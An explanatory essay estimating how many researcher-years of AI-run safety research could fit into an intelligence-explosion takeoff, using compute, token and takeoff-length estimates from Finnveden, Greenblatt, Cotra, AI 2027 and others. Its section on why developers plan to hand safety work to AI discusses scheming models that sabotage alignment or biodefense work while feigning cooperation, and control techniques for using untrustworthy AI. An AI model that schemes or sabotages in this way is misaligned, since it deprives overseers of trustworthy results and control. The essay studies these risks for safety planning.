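# How much safety research could be done during an intelligence explosion

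## What the estimate counts and why people make it

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems do most AI research and so speed up the creation of more capable AI systems. In the 1950s and 1960s, Alan Turing and the mathematician I. J. Good saw that AI able to help with AI research would speed it up, producing better AI that would help more, though their argument was purely theoretical at the time. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, reduces the argument to whether doubling the research effort on a developer's algorithms, while keeping the same chips, at least doubles the algorithms' quality. If it does, the same hardware can support twice the AI research effort, which produces the next doubling, and the loop continues until it meets some other limit. If not, each round yields less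 than the one before and the acceleration dies away. Estimates from past algorithmic research leave both outcomes possible, but according to the article there is a good chance that the loop would sustain itself.

People worry that the loop will end in superintelligence, which is AI far beyond the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Forecasters define milestones on the way there. One is the Automated Coder, the AI Futures Project forecasting group's name for an AI that fully automates software engineering. A later one is top-expert-dominating AI, which outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The takeoff period is the time between an early milestone of research automation and a later milestone of far greater capability. Each estimate uses its own two milestones, so two forecasters' takeoff periods can differ by a year only because they start from different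 milestones.

No developer claims to have reached full automation. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes the company delegating a growing share of AI development to its own models, but says "we are not there yet" about an AI that could design its successor unaided.

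### Why developers plan to hand safety research to AI

Safety research here means work on keeping AI systems under human direction. Much of it concerns alignment, the work of getting a model to follow human intentions and values. Two related fields are interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and control, a set of techniques for getting useful work from a model that may be untrustworthy.

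The published safety plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all give AI systems a growing part in making later AI systems safe. Ajeya Cotra, who led technical AI safety grantmaking in 2024 at the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), pointed this out in a February 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. OpenAI says its automated researcher should advance alignment as well as deep learning. Anthropic said in August 2026 that automating alignment research becomes more important as AI begins to build itself, because safety research has to keep pace.

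The reasoning is mostly about speed. Cotra imagines that once AI has fully or almost fully automated research at a leading developer, progress she would otherwise have expected to take ten, twenty or thirty years might arrive in a year or two, or even in six months. Human safety researchers would have only their usual working hours in that time. But the same automation would also create an enormous supply of research labor, and Cotra wants as much of it as possible redirected from making AI more capable to protecting people from the next generation of AI. That generation, once under control, would help with the one after it. She admits that this sounds crazy to many people who worry about AI risk, but replies that although cars made drive-by shootings possible, the police got cars too.

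The comparison with cars is limited because an AI, unlike a car, might have an interest in the outcome. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Cotra, raised the usual objection that somebody who thinks alignment is very hard would have to assume that any solution the AI proposed was sabotage. An AI that pretends to share its developers' aims while working against them is said to be scheming. Cotra agrees that misalignment is a huge obstacle, and she thinks it would affect more than alignment research. An AI that wanted to keep the option of threatening people with a bioweapon would have as much reason to do bad work on biodefense as on alignment. People would have to either check the work, which slows everything down, or stop checking it and risk handing over power. She is still fairly optimistic that control techniques can get useful work out of early systems. Fortune (2026) reported that some people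 hope self-improving AI will produce a breakthrough in alignment, while many safety experts fear pursuing it at all.

Cotra says the plan needs two things even if the AI is trustworthy. First, there has to be a window, by default at least six months or a year long, in which AI is already very useful for safety research but not yet uncontrollable. If AI passed through that window in days, people would probably not notice until too late. Second, AI's capabilities have to arrive in a useful order. An AI that was brilliant at making the next model learn more efficiently but poor at everything else would leave less time for safety work without doing any of it. Cotra worries about this more for philosophy, negotiation and policy design than for technical safety, because much technical safety research resembles the machine-learning research that AI companies already train their models to do.

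So the plan depends on how many researcher-years of safety work can be done between the first automated researchers and superintelligence. If the answer is a few hundred, AI labor adds little to what people will do anyway. If it is in the hundreds of thousands, the amount of labor is probably no longer the main constraint, and attention should move to whether anyone can trust and direct the AI labor.

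The estimate also matters for decisions that people must make beforehand. According to Scientific American, Anthropic has written that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development so that alignment research can keep up. The value of such a pause depends on how much safety work can be done in each extra month. A developer that slows down alone can do so only within its lead, the number of months a rival needs to reach its present capability. Estimating how much safety work changes risk also requires the hazard, the chance per month of a catastrophe given that none has happened yet. Safety work should lower the hazard, but each month spent on it adds another month of exposure to that risk.

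### The accounting

The estimate counts AI work in researcher-equivalents. One researcher-equivalent is the amount of AI work that yields as much research as one full-time human researcher, so one researcher-equivalent working for a year supplies one researcher-year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the Oxford research institute Forethought, measures AI research effort in nearly the same way, by the number of remote human researchers needed to make an equal contribution.

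Other figures are easily mistaken for an estimate of researcher-equivalents. OpenAI's September announcement reported 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure shows how much work OpenAI is handing to agents but doesn't show how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends a day on an experiment no competent researcher would have run has contributed a workday but perhaps zero researcher-equivalents.

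The unit also becomes less precise for the most capable AIs. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that in some fields, exceptional human researchers are hundreds of times more productive than their peers, so a modest gain in an AI's ability could matter more than a large gain in the number of copies. Once an AI finds things that no team of ordinary researchers would have found, it is hard to say how many ordinary researchers it equals. So estimates for AI near human level are more reliable than estimates for the last months before superintelligence.

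With the unit in hand, the safety labor budget, meaning the total researcher-years of safety work available during the takeoff period, is a product of four factors:

Safety labor budget = AI workforce × safety share × years × trusted fraction

The AI workforce is the average number of researcher-equivalents the developer can run over the period. The safety share is the fraction of the developer's computing power, including the AI labor run on it, that goes to safety research. The years are the length of the takeoff period, plus any time a pause adds. The trusted fraction is the part of the AI safety work whose results people can justifiably rely on.

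*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the number of AI systems developers can run at a given level of ability was growing about 25-fold a year, 2.5-fold from additional chips and tenfold from systems becoming cheaper to run. Averaging the workforce into a single figure therefore hides very rapid growth.

Here is an illustration, whose numbers later sections vary. Take 1,000,000 researcher-equivalents, a round number of the size that large stocks of AI chips suggest. Let 5 percent of them work on safety, a guess at what a developer under competitive pressure might set aside, and let the takeoff period last 1.5 years, a middling assumption. Then

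1,000,000 × 0.05 × 1.5 = 75,000 researcher-years

before any discount for trust. That is the same as 50,000 researcher-equivalents working on safety for eighteen months. If people could rely on only a fifth of the results, the budget would fall to 15,000.

The estimate of 75,000 researcher-years should not be read as a forecast, because it multiplies several guesses and their errors multiply too. If the guesses for workforce, share and years are all too high by a factor of three, the answer is about 2,800 researcher-years, and if they are all too low by that much, it is about 2 million.

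The safety share is the only one of the four factors that a developer can choose, and Cotra thinks it is where the plan is most likely to fail. She told 80,000 Hours that companies say they will use AI for safety but have not said what fraction of their AI labor will go to it, and that they will face heavy competitive pressure at that stage. In her example, a company has AI labor equivalent to 100,000 people, of which perhaps 100 work on safety. At that share, 0.1%, the total in the illustration above falls from 75,000 researcher-years to 1,500.

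### Today's human field as a yardstick

Seventy-five thousand researcher-years is easier to picture next to the number of people who do this work now. The best recent headcount is *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong. It lists organizations that work on technical AI safety and gives an intuitive guess at the number of full-time equivalents (FTEs) at each, based on staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and research output. The total for 2025 was 604 FTEs at 67 active organizations. A separate list for governance, policy and advocacy came to about 500.

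The technical figure is probably too low. It leaves out researchers who split their time between safety and other work, however much they contribute. One commenter thought that Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, against the 30 in the post. Another noticed that the author's figures for past years were higher than in the 2022 edition, and inferred that the present figure might be 50 to 100 percent too low. That inference is less reliable because the author had also changed the method for estimating earlier years, which alone raised those figures.

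A second count covers the large developers. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a reprint of a March 2026 Bloomberg Opinion column by Parmy Olson, gives 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, made the count by searching LinkedIn, company websites and news articles. The LessWrong post lists 85 people at the first three companies and none at xAI. Much of the gap must come from definitions, since Glass.ai also included temporary fellows, bug bounty participants and people who keep chatbots from harming users' mental health. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called Glass.ai's figure too low and declined to supply a better one.

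The table divides 75,000 researcher-years by the size of the field on each way of counting it.

| Who counts | People | Years to supply 75,000 researcher-years |
|---|---|---|
| Technical safety staff, 2025 | 604 | 124 |
| The same, with Glass.ai's 373 in place of the 85 at the large developers | 892 | 84 |
| Technical and non-technical staff together | 1,104 | 68 |
| Technical staff, if the true number is twice the count | 1,208 | 62 |

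On the plainest reading, the technical field at its present size would need about 124 years to supply the 75,000 researcher-years, and at least several decades under any reasonable definitions. If the field kept growing at 21 percent a year, the rate given in the LessWrong post, it would supply them in about 17 years, by which time it would have about 15,000 people. In the pessimistic case, Cotra's ratio implies 1,500 researcher-years, which the field at its present size would supply in about two and a half years.

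These comparisons measure labor, and ten times the labor does not give ten times the results. The 604 people working for 124 years could read what their predecessors had found, drop the approaches that failed and train successors on the ones that worked. Fifty thousand researcher-equivalents who start together have eighteen months for all of that, and many of them will duplicate each other's work or wait for the same experiment to finish. Many researchers working at once therefore achieve less than the same labor spread over time, a loss called the parallelization penalty. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that abundant AI labor will speed up mathematics and computer science, where researchers can get far by reasoning and simulation, much more than fields that need slow or expensive experiments. Safety research includes both kinds of work.

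A problem's size also doesn't show how much labor it needs. One commenter on the LessWrong post listed past projects that might serve as a guide, including the Apollo program, at about 400,000 people, and the law of universal gravitation, at one. The numbers came from ChatGPT, so each deserves little weight on its own.

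## From chips to researcher-equivalents

The illustration above assumed a workforce of 1,000,000 researcher-equivalents. People who estimate that number usually start with chips. They calculate how much text a developer's chips could generate each second by running its best model, then decide how much generated text is equivalent to one second of a researcher's work. The second step is mostly guesswork, and it is the main reason published estimates of the workforce differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

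### Finnveden's calculation

Lukas Finnveden, then at Open Philanthropy, published an unusually explicit version of the calculation in 2023. He imagines a cautious group of developers that leads its rivals. The group advances as fast as it can until going further would pose a significant risk of AI takeover, then stops and puts all its effort into alignment. Finnveden asks how much research the group's AI could do on the chips that trained it.

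Finnveden starts from an estimate that the world's GPUs and TPUs, the two main kinds of AI chip, could perform about 4 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations per second at the start of 2023. Most of that capacity was on chips poorly suited to running the best models, so he treats the figure as a guide to what chipmakers could supply if they switched production to AI. The group he considers has a quarter of this capacity, or 10²¹ operations per second, which is roughly the peak output of three million Nvidia A100 chips.

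If the group trains a model on those chips for a year at half their peak output, the training run uses about 1.6 × 10²⁸ operations. (Finnveden gives 3 × 10²⁸, the figure before halving, but his next number includes the halving.) According to the Chinchilla rule, a 2022 finding by DeepMind, a training run uses its computing power best with about 20 tokens of text per parameter. A token is a piece of text averaging a little less than a word, and a parameter is one of the numbers that training adjusts. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a run of this size that follows this rule produces a model with about 11 trillion parameters.

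Generating text is cheaper than training on it, at about two operations per parameter for each token. The model therefore needs about 22 trillion operations per token, and the same chips at the same half of peak output can generate

5 × 10²⁰ ÷ 2.2 × 10¹³ ≈ 23 million tokens per second.

Finnveden takes this figure from an earlier post and rounds it to 20 million in his main text. The true number could be higher or lower. Chips usually run further below their peak speed when generating text than when training, because they spend much of the time fetching parameters from memory. But many current models use only some of their parameters for each token, which reduces the computation per token.

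Finnveden then assumes that 100 tokens yield as much alignment progress as one second of a human researcher's work, and that the model can do this work safely. To estimate how fast a single AI researcher would work, he supposes that the 100 tokens come from ten parallel streams of ten tokens each, and guesses that each stream produces 50 tokens per second. The AI would then do a second's worth of human research in a fifth of a second, making it five times as fast as a person. Because it works around the clock while a person works eight hours a day, it is 15 times as fast over a month.

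His conclusion is that each month of the group's lead buys the work of 15,000 human researchers for 15 months.

### Redoing the sum

That total is too low by a factor of three on his own assumptions, and one of the numbers leading to it is wrong.

Finnveden derives the 15,000 in a footnote by multiplying 0.01 researcher-seconds per token by 23 million tokens per second, writing the result as 6 × 10¹¹ tokens per second, and dividing by the speedup of 15. But 0.01 times 23 million is 230,000, and 6 × 10¹¹ divided by 15 is 40 billion. He must have divided 230,000 by 15, which does give about 15,000. The 6 × 10¹¹ is probably left over from another version of the calculation, since it equals the number of researcher-seconds the AIs would produce in a month.

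The working day is what changes the answer. The speedup of 15 includes a factor of three because the AI works 24 hours and the person works eight. The total of 230,000 doesn't include that factor, since it compares the AIs with people who never stop working. Dividing one by the other loses the factor of three. With an eight-hour day in both places, the recalculation goes like this:

230,000 researcher-seconds per second × 2,592,000 seconds in a month ≈ 6 × 10¹¹ researcher-seconds per month

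6 × 10¹¹ ÷ 864,000 working seconds in a researcher's month ≈ 690,000 researcher-months per month

690,000 ÷ 15 ≈ 46,000 researchers, each working 15 months

Counting token streams checks this without referring to the working day. If each stream produces 50 tokens per second, 23 million tokens per second is enough for 460,000 streams. An AI researcher uses ten streams, so the chips can run 46,000 researchers. The published figure of 15,000 would leave about two-thirds of the chips idle.

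So running these chips for a month supplies about 57,500 researcher-years, compared with about 19,000 using the published figures. The 604 people in the 2025 count of technical safety staff would need about 95 years to do 57,500 researcher-years of work.

In the terms of the safety labor budget, the AI workforce here is 690,000 researcher-equivalents, assuming a human researcher works eight hours every day of the month. If a full-time researcher instead works 2,000 hours a year, the figure is about a million, which matches the workforce in the illustration. The match is partly luck, since a different guess about the tokens would have changed the figure. Finnveden's group also uses all its chips to run AI researchers, leaving none for experiments, and devotes all their labor to alignment.

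Finnveden also considers a larger variant, in which the group trains with 1,000 times as much computing power in four months, using 3,000 times as many chips. By the Chinchilla rule, the model has about 32 times as many parameters, so each token takes 32 times as much computing power, and the chips can generate nearly 100 times as many tokens per second. He concludes that the group would have 1.5 million researchers working 15 months for each month of lead. The recalculation raises the number of researchers to about 4.6 million.

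The larger variant would need about 750 times the 2023 world stock of chips, which would be hard to obtain, and its training run would use 1.5 × 10³¹ operations. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, recalled an estimate from the research institute Epoch AI that aggressive spending might allow runs of about 10³⁰ operations by 2030. Finnveden's larger variant would use fifteen times as many operations. His smaller variant is at the low end of the range of 10²⁸ to 10²⁹ operations that Greenblatt expected for 2029 or 2030.

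Both variants leave out improvements made after the group stops. Finnveden says that running the AI at lower numerical precision, or training a smaller one to imitate it, could increase the workforce further. He also mentions a separate model in which the group keeps making its AIs more efficient without making them more dangerous, and gets 10 to 1,000 times as many researcher-hours.

### What a researcher costs in tokens

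Finnveden says he more or less made up the figure of 100 tokens per researcher-second. This number matters most, because the workforce is inversely proportional to it.

One hundred tokens per second is 2.9 million tokens in an eight-hour day, far more than any person writes, says or thinks in words. The allowance covers drafts, checking, dead ends and whatever else the AI needs to match a person's output. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner assumed that people think at about 100 tokens per minute, a rough order of magnitude based on the speed of an internal monologue. That is 48,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, a sixtieth of Finnveden's allowance.

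The table shows how Finnveden's smaller variant, with the corrected accounting, changes with the number of tokens. The last column uses the illustration's other guesses, a 5 percent safety share and a 1.5-year takeoff, before any discount for trust.

| Tokens per researcher-second | AI researchers at 15 times human speed | Researcher-equivalents | Safety labor budget in researcher-years |
|---|---|---|---|
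| 10 | 460,000 | 6.9 million | 520,000 |
| 100 | 46,000 | 690,000 | 52,000 |
| 1,000 | 4,600 | 69,000 | 5,200 |

At Aschenbrenner's rate the same chips would supply about 41 million researcher-equivalents. I don't think anybody has good grounds for choosing between these rows.

 Finnveden himself asked for better analysis of how much useful work people could safely get from such systems.

The table fixes the speed at 15 times a person's, which holds only if extra tokens go into parallel streams. If the AI has to think for longer before each step, the extra tokens come one after another. At 1,000 tokens per researcher-second, split into ten streams of 100 tokens each, the chips would still run 46,000 researchers, but each would be only 1.5 times as fast as a person. The total would still be 69,000 researcher-equivalents. Greenblatt noted in 2025 that reasoning models, which write out long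 chains of thought before answering, were already sometimes slower than people. He also put a model's ordinary writing speed at about 100 tokens per second, twice Finnveden's guess. That would give Finnveden's group 23,000 researchers at 30 times human speed, leaving the group's total unchanged.

The compute needed per token also varies. Greenblatt points out that today's models can read a long document almost all at once, perhaps a million tokens in a minute or less, but must write one token at a time. An AI researcher that mostly reads code and logs would process far more tokens per second than one that mostly writes, and would use less compute per token.

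One reader of Finnveden's calculation pointed out that the number of tokens an AI researcher uses affects how soon it arrives. If research takes 1,000 or more tokens per researcher-second, developers have to run the system for roughly 50,000 to a million tokens before they learn whether it did well, which makes training slow and expensive. At 10 tokens or fewer, they can improve it quickly. If that is right, a working AI researcher that is very expensive to run may not stay so for long.

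### Copies times speed

Other estimators describe the workforce as a number of copies, each running at some multiple of human speed. Multiplying the two gives the number of researcher-equivalents, provided that the speed multiple and the researcher-equivalent total use the same convention for working hours.

Greenblatt does count them consistently. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he starts from a training run of 10²⁸ to 10²⁹ operations and a rough conversion from tokens to labor, which he doesn't spell out. This gives him 100 million human-equivalent workers, a figure that already accounts for AIs working day and night. He cuts this to 10 million because the AI may need a lot of computing power per task to reach the required ability. He then wants every worker to be as good as Alec Radford, a researcher known for many of the field's most important ideas, and supposes that this reduces the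 number by another factor of ten, to 1 million.

The speed comes from four guesses:

- The AIs are 5 times as fast as people at any given moment.
- They gain a factor of 3 by working at all hours.
- They gain a factor of 2 by handing some subtasks to a weaker but much faster AI.
- They gain another factor of 2 from better coordination, because copies that branch off from the same point share everything it knew.

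The product is 60, which Greenblatt rounds down to 50. He gets this speed by running fewer copies, so his million workers become 20,000 copies at 50 times human speed, and the total is still equivalent to a million top researchers. He expects OpenAI to have 2,000 to 5,000 researchers by then, and thinks they might be equivalent to only 200 to 400 Radfords. At that rate his workforce would equal something like 5 to 10 million ordinary researchers, so the gap between it and Finnveden's is larger than it appears from the headline numbers.

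Greenblatt calls some of these estimates trashy, and one of them could easily be too high by a factor of five. He thinks a developer would do best to use about a fifth of its computing power for algorithmic research to run AI researchers, and the rest for experiments. He doesn't say whether the 100 million allows for this. If it doesn't, the estimate falls from 20,000 copies to 4,000.

Greenblatt also considers the cost of the workforce. The first AI able to do a research engineer's job might need $10 million to $20 million of computing power a year. He says that 1,000 of them at $10 million each would cost $100 billion, about what he thinks a leading developer would have available, but the correct total is $10 billion. If a developer with $100 billion of computing power spent a fifth of it on such engineers, it could run only 1,000 to 2,000 of them, far fewer than a million. Greenblatt expects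 the shortage to be brief, because developers have usually cut the cost of a new ability quickly after first reaching it.

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project, puts the key milestones within months of each other in 2027. A fictional company called OpenBrain first runs 200,000 copies of a coding AI, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times human speed. That equals 1.5 million such coders at normal speed, but coding is only part of research. Some months later, the company runs 300,000 copies of a better system at about 50 times human speed, each better at AI research than any person. *AI 2027* presents this as one plausible course of events and acknowledges large uncertainty.

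Aschenbrenner's 2024 figure is the largest. He expected fleets of tens of millions of GPUs by 2027 and thought they could run perhaps 100 million researcher-equivalents. He suggested that a developer could accept some loss of efficiency to run 1 million copies at about 100 times human speed instead of more copies at about five times. He thought the AIs would soon find improvements that let all 100 million run at 100 times human speed.

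| Estimate | Copies | Speed | Copies × speed | Each equal to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finnveden, as published | 15,000 | 15 | 225,000 | a researcher |
| Finnveden, recalculated | 46,000 | 15 | 690,000 | a researcher |
| Finnveden's larger variant, recalculated | 4.6 million | 15 | 69 million | a researcher |
| Greenblatt | 20,000 | 50 | 1 million | a top researcher |
| *AI 2027*, coding AI | 50,000 | 30 | 1.5 million | one of the best coders |
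| *AI 2027*, later system | 300,000 | 50 | 15 million | better than any researcher |
| Aschenbrenner | 1 million | 100 | 100 million | a person thinking 100 tokens per minute |

Hardware explains little of the gap between Aschenbrenner's estimate and Finnveden's smaller variant. A hundred million people thinking nonstop at 100 tokens per minute would produce about 170 million tokens per second, seven times what Finnveden's chips generate. The remaining factor of 60 arises because Finnveden assumes that each hour of a researcher's work takes more tokens. On that assumption, Aschenbrenner's fleet would supply about 5 million researcher-equivalents, each working eight hours a day.

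Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* claims only that, shortly after full automation, it will be possible to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. Every row of the table is consistent with that, and none of the estimates requires the AIs to take little compute in absolute terms. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* objects that being able to run the copies is not a reason to run them, because each copy takes chips away from experiments. By this argument, a developer whose AI has ideas no better than its best human researcher's should run none.

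### Thirty thousand agents

According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform. This is in the same range as Greenblatt's projection of 20,000 copies and the recalculated 46,000. If each agent were equivalent to a researcher working around the clock, the 30,000 agents would equal about 90,000 researchers working eight-hour days.

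Anthropic rates its research and development on a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where AI works fully autonomously. In August, Claude had reached AL4 for 26 percent of the work, meaning it could complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervised. None of the measured work was at AL5, so people were still choosing the tasks and judging the results.

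Like OpenAI's count of agent workdays, a count of agents doesn't show how much research each agent does. Mint reports that Anthropic's monitors analyzed more than a billion agent decisions in August. If all of them came from these 30,000 agents, each agent made about one decision every 80 seconds. In 80 seconds, Finnveden's AI researcher would do as much research as a human does in 400 seconds.

Finnveden also concedes that replacing a whole researcher with some number of tokens is unrealistic, because AIs will have a very different mix of strengths from people. He finds it plausible that a better simple model would automate research one task at a time, with each task becoming easy to do in any quantity once AI can do it. In that case, 30,000 agents could write more code than any research staff could use while a few hundred people still chose the experiments. Doubling the number of agents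 would then add very little research.

The rate of progress gives a rough check on these estimates. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, assessed progress inside Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to Globaia's summary, METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speedup, mainly by helping human researchers. Aschenbrenner had expected AI to speed up work by 1.5 to 2 times in 2026 or 2027, when it could do much of an engineer's job but still had blind spots. His estimate of 100 million researchers was for a later stage.

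That pace can be used to estimate the labor behind it. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that doubling overall AI progress would take staff working about five times as fast. If a company has 2,000 research staff, the low end of Greenblatt's guess for OpenAI, and the whole speedup comes from agents, then the agents add the work of about 8,000 people, or roughly one researcher-equivalent for every four agents running. The true ratio could be several times higher or lower, because the staff number is an assumption, METR's range is wide, and a team that works five times as fast usually gets more done than a team five times as large.

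## How long the period lasts and when the labor arrives

The number of researcher-years depends on how long the period lasts, which the illustration assumed was 1.5 years. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals from the AI Futures Project in August 2026, uses the same figure for the time from Automated Coder to top-expert-dominating AI if developers go at full speed. The group picked the number "for the sake of example", to show how a regulator might set a limit on risk, and says it is highly uncertain about the speed. Other forecasters give anything from a few months to more than three years. Some of this range reflects real disagreement about AI, but the forecasters also measure between different start and end points.

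### Where the clocks start and stop

Ajeya Cotra uses the term "crunch time" for the period in which AI is rapidly accelerating AI research. She told 80,000 Hours that, by default, about 12 months would pass between the automation of AI research and vastly superhuman AI. She holds that figure loosely, since she also mentions 6 months, 18 months and even six years in the interview. Her interviewer, Rob Wiblin, summarized her view as "perhaps a year or less". Cotra and Kelsey Piper wrote earlier, in *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, that an AI able to replace a developer's whole staff would multiply the developer's workforce by 100,000 and could lead to vastly superhuman systems in under a year.

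Cotra measures from the point when AI research is fully automated. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, she defines this as when the leading developer could fire all its technical staff and lose less than 25 percent of its rate of progress. An Automated Coder doesn't meet that standard, because a developer that had one could replace all its coders but would still need people to decide what to research. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a mathematical model of AI progress, the AI must then acquire research taste, meaning skill at choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from them. It fully automates AI research only when its taste matches that of the best human researcher. The 1.5 years therefore includes a stretch of partial automation before Cotra's starting point, and it ends before superintelligence.

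Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers, gives a 30 percent chance that getting from Automated Coder to superintelligence takes less than a year and a 60 percent chance that it takes less than three. The model's own figures were 26 and 43 percent. He raised the three-year figure much more because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy, which takes time to have an effect.

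Forethought researchers Davidson and Houlden (2025) instead estimate how much AI progress could happen in a year in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They start counting when AI can replace each of a developer's researchers with 30 equally capable AIs thinking at 30 times human speed. They measure progress in years at the recent pace, about a tenfold rise per year in effective compute, which is the computing power used for AI development adjusted for better algorithms. Three such years separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT, and another three separated ChatGPT from OpenAI's o3. They think there is about a 60 percent chance that better software alone will produce at least three years of progress in one year or less, and about a 20 percent chance that it will produce at least ten.

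| Forecaster | Clock starts | Clock stops | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, pacing proposals | Automated Coder | Top-expert-dominating AI | 1.5 years, as an example |
| Lifland, AI Futures Project | Automated Coder | Superintelligence | 30% under 1 year, 60% under 3 years |
| Cotra, 80,000 Hours | AI research automated | Vastly superhuman AI | About 12 months |
| Cotra and Piper | AI able to replace a developer's staff | Vastly superhuman AI | Possibly under a year |
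| Davidson and Houlden | AI research automated, with 900 times the labor | 3 years of progress | 60% within a year, 40% within 4 months |
| Davidson and Houlden | The same | 10 years of progress | 20% within a year, 10% within 4 months |

To convert Davidson and Houlden's percentages into a length of time, we have to guess how many years of ordinary progress separate automated research from superintelligence. Their estimate is close to Cotra's if the gap is three years, but a one-year takeoff is unlikely if it is ten.

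### What makes the period short

Davidson and Houlden's model has three main inputs: how much faster software improves on the day AI takes over the research, whether progress then speeds up or slows down, and how far software is from its physical limits. They use a range of 2 to 32 times for the initial speedup, with a median of 8. They hold compute fixed and attribute half of recent AI progress to it, so software must improve six times as fast as before to produce three years of total progress in one year.

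If software progress kept its initial speed for the year, their range would give a 60 percent chance of at least a sixfold speedup and a 17 percent chance of the twentyfold speedup needed for ten years of progress. These are close to their published results of 57 and 18 percent before rounding. The feedback loop has little effect on the one-year figures because it speeds up progress in some simulations and lets it slow in others. But it has a large effect over shorter periods, since a constant speed would give only a 21 percent chance of three years of progress in four months, about half the chance they report.

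So the estimate rests largely on the initial speedup, for which the evidence is thin. Davidson and Houlden cite a survey of five researchers who, when asked directly, expected AI progress to go 2 to 20 times faster, with a geometric mean of 5. When the same people estimated each source of speedup separately, the mean rose to 14. These two means correspond to software speedups of 10 and 28, so the median of 8 is a little cautious.

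The two groups also differ about the feedback loop. Davidson and Houlden think it about 60 percent likely that software progress accelerates after the initial jump, at least for a while, but at their median settings each doubling of software quality takes at most 11 percent less time than the one before. The AI Futures Project instead asks whether better research taste alone could make each doubling of AI's speedup of research take less time than the last. In its December 2025 median case it could not, and each doubling takes 20 percent longer. In the group's older model, behind *AI 2027*, each doubling takes about 30 percent less time. Ignoring the contribution of additional chips, five doublings take 2.8 times as long as the first doubling in the older model and 7.4 times as long in the newer one.

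Erdil and Barnett, whom Davidson and Houlden cite, doubt that a software-driven explosion would last beyond a single tenfold improvement in algorithms. If they are right, better software alone would not quickly produce superintelligence, and the remaining progress would depend on building more chips.

### Recent updates

The newest revisions have moved the start of the period more than its length. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026). Their medians for top-expert-dominating AI also moved about 1.5 years earlier, so the gap between the milestones stayed roughly the same. Kokotajlo's median for full automation of AI research is the end of 2028, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change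 the ending*.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added training runs to its simulation of an AI takeoff, because an improvement in training methods does nothing until a developer trains a model with it. The change made takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. Kokotajlo and Lifland both then adjusted their own forecasts to be faster than the model's. Their colleague Brendan Halstead set a minimum length of six months on about a quarter of the simulated takeoffs, chosen at random, because the model may have missed research steps that must happen one after another. He also capped most of the long takeoffs at two, five or ten years to allow for AI speeding up chip production.

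The group also clarified that all its forecasts assume developers move as fast as technically feasible. Davidson and Houlden likewise assume that nobody pauses to understand what the AIs have done, check that it is safe or assess legal risk. The lengths in the table are therefore close to minimums if people insist on doing any of these things.

### Most of the labor comes at the end

Labor does not arrive evenly over the period, however long it lasts. Suppose a developer's computing power doubles every 6 months for 18 months. The second six months then provide twice as many compute-months as the first six, and the last six provide four times as many as the first six. The last six months therefore account for 57 percent (4/7) of the total, and the first six for 14 percent.

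That counts only growth in chips. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates 25-fold yearly growth when AI becoming cheaper to run is also included. At that rate, 81 percent of the labor would come in the last six months and 56 percent in the last three. The AIs working in those months would also be better at research, unless the developer had used all its gains to run more copies of the old ones.

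Davidson and Houlden describe a more extreme case, using Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that a million-fold rise in effective compute might allow 1,000 times as many copies, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. On that basis, six years of progress would take a developer from 30,000 AIs at 30 times human speed to 30 million at 120 times human speed. Copies times speed would grow from 900,000 to 3.6 billion. If this happened over one year at a steady growth rate, half of the year's labor would arrive in the last month.

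This affects the illustration, which assumed an average workforce of a million. If the workforce is a million on the first day and grows only as fast as compute, doubling every six months, the safety labor budget rises from 75,000 researcher-years to about 250,000. If it is a million on the last day, the budget falls to about 32,000. The last section's estimates give the developer's workforce at a particular moment, so being wrong about which moment can change the budget about eightfold.

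With compute doubling every six months, the end milestone matters far more than the start. Starting the count six months earlier adds 7 percent to the labor, while stopping it six months later more than doubles the total. Cotra and the AI Futures Project start counting at different points, but this affects total labor less than whether they stop at top-expert-dominating AI or at superintelligence.

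Total labor overstates how much is useful, because people or AIs have to apply the results before the period ends. If testing a finding, deciding to adopt it and training a safer model with it takes three months, then the last three months of research come too late to help. Those months contain a third of the labor if it grows only as fast as the chip supply, and more than half if it grows 25-fold a year. However, the AI Futures Project argues that extra time is worth most late in the period because the AIs are smarter then, which matters for anyone planning a deliberate slowdown.

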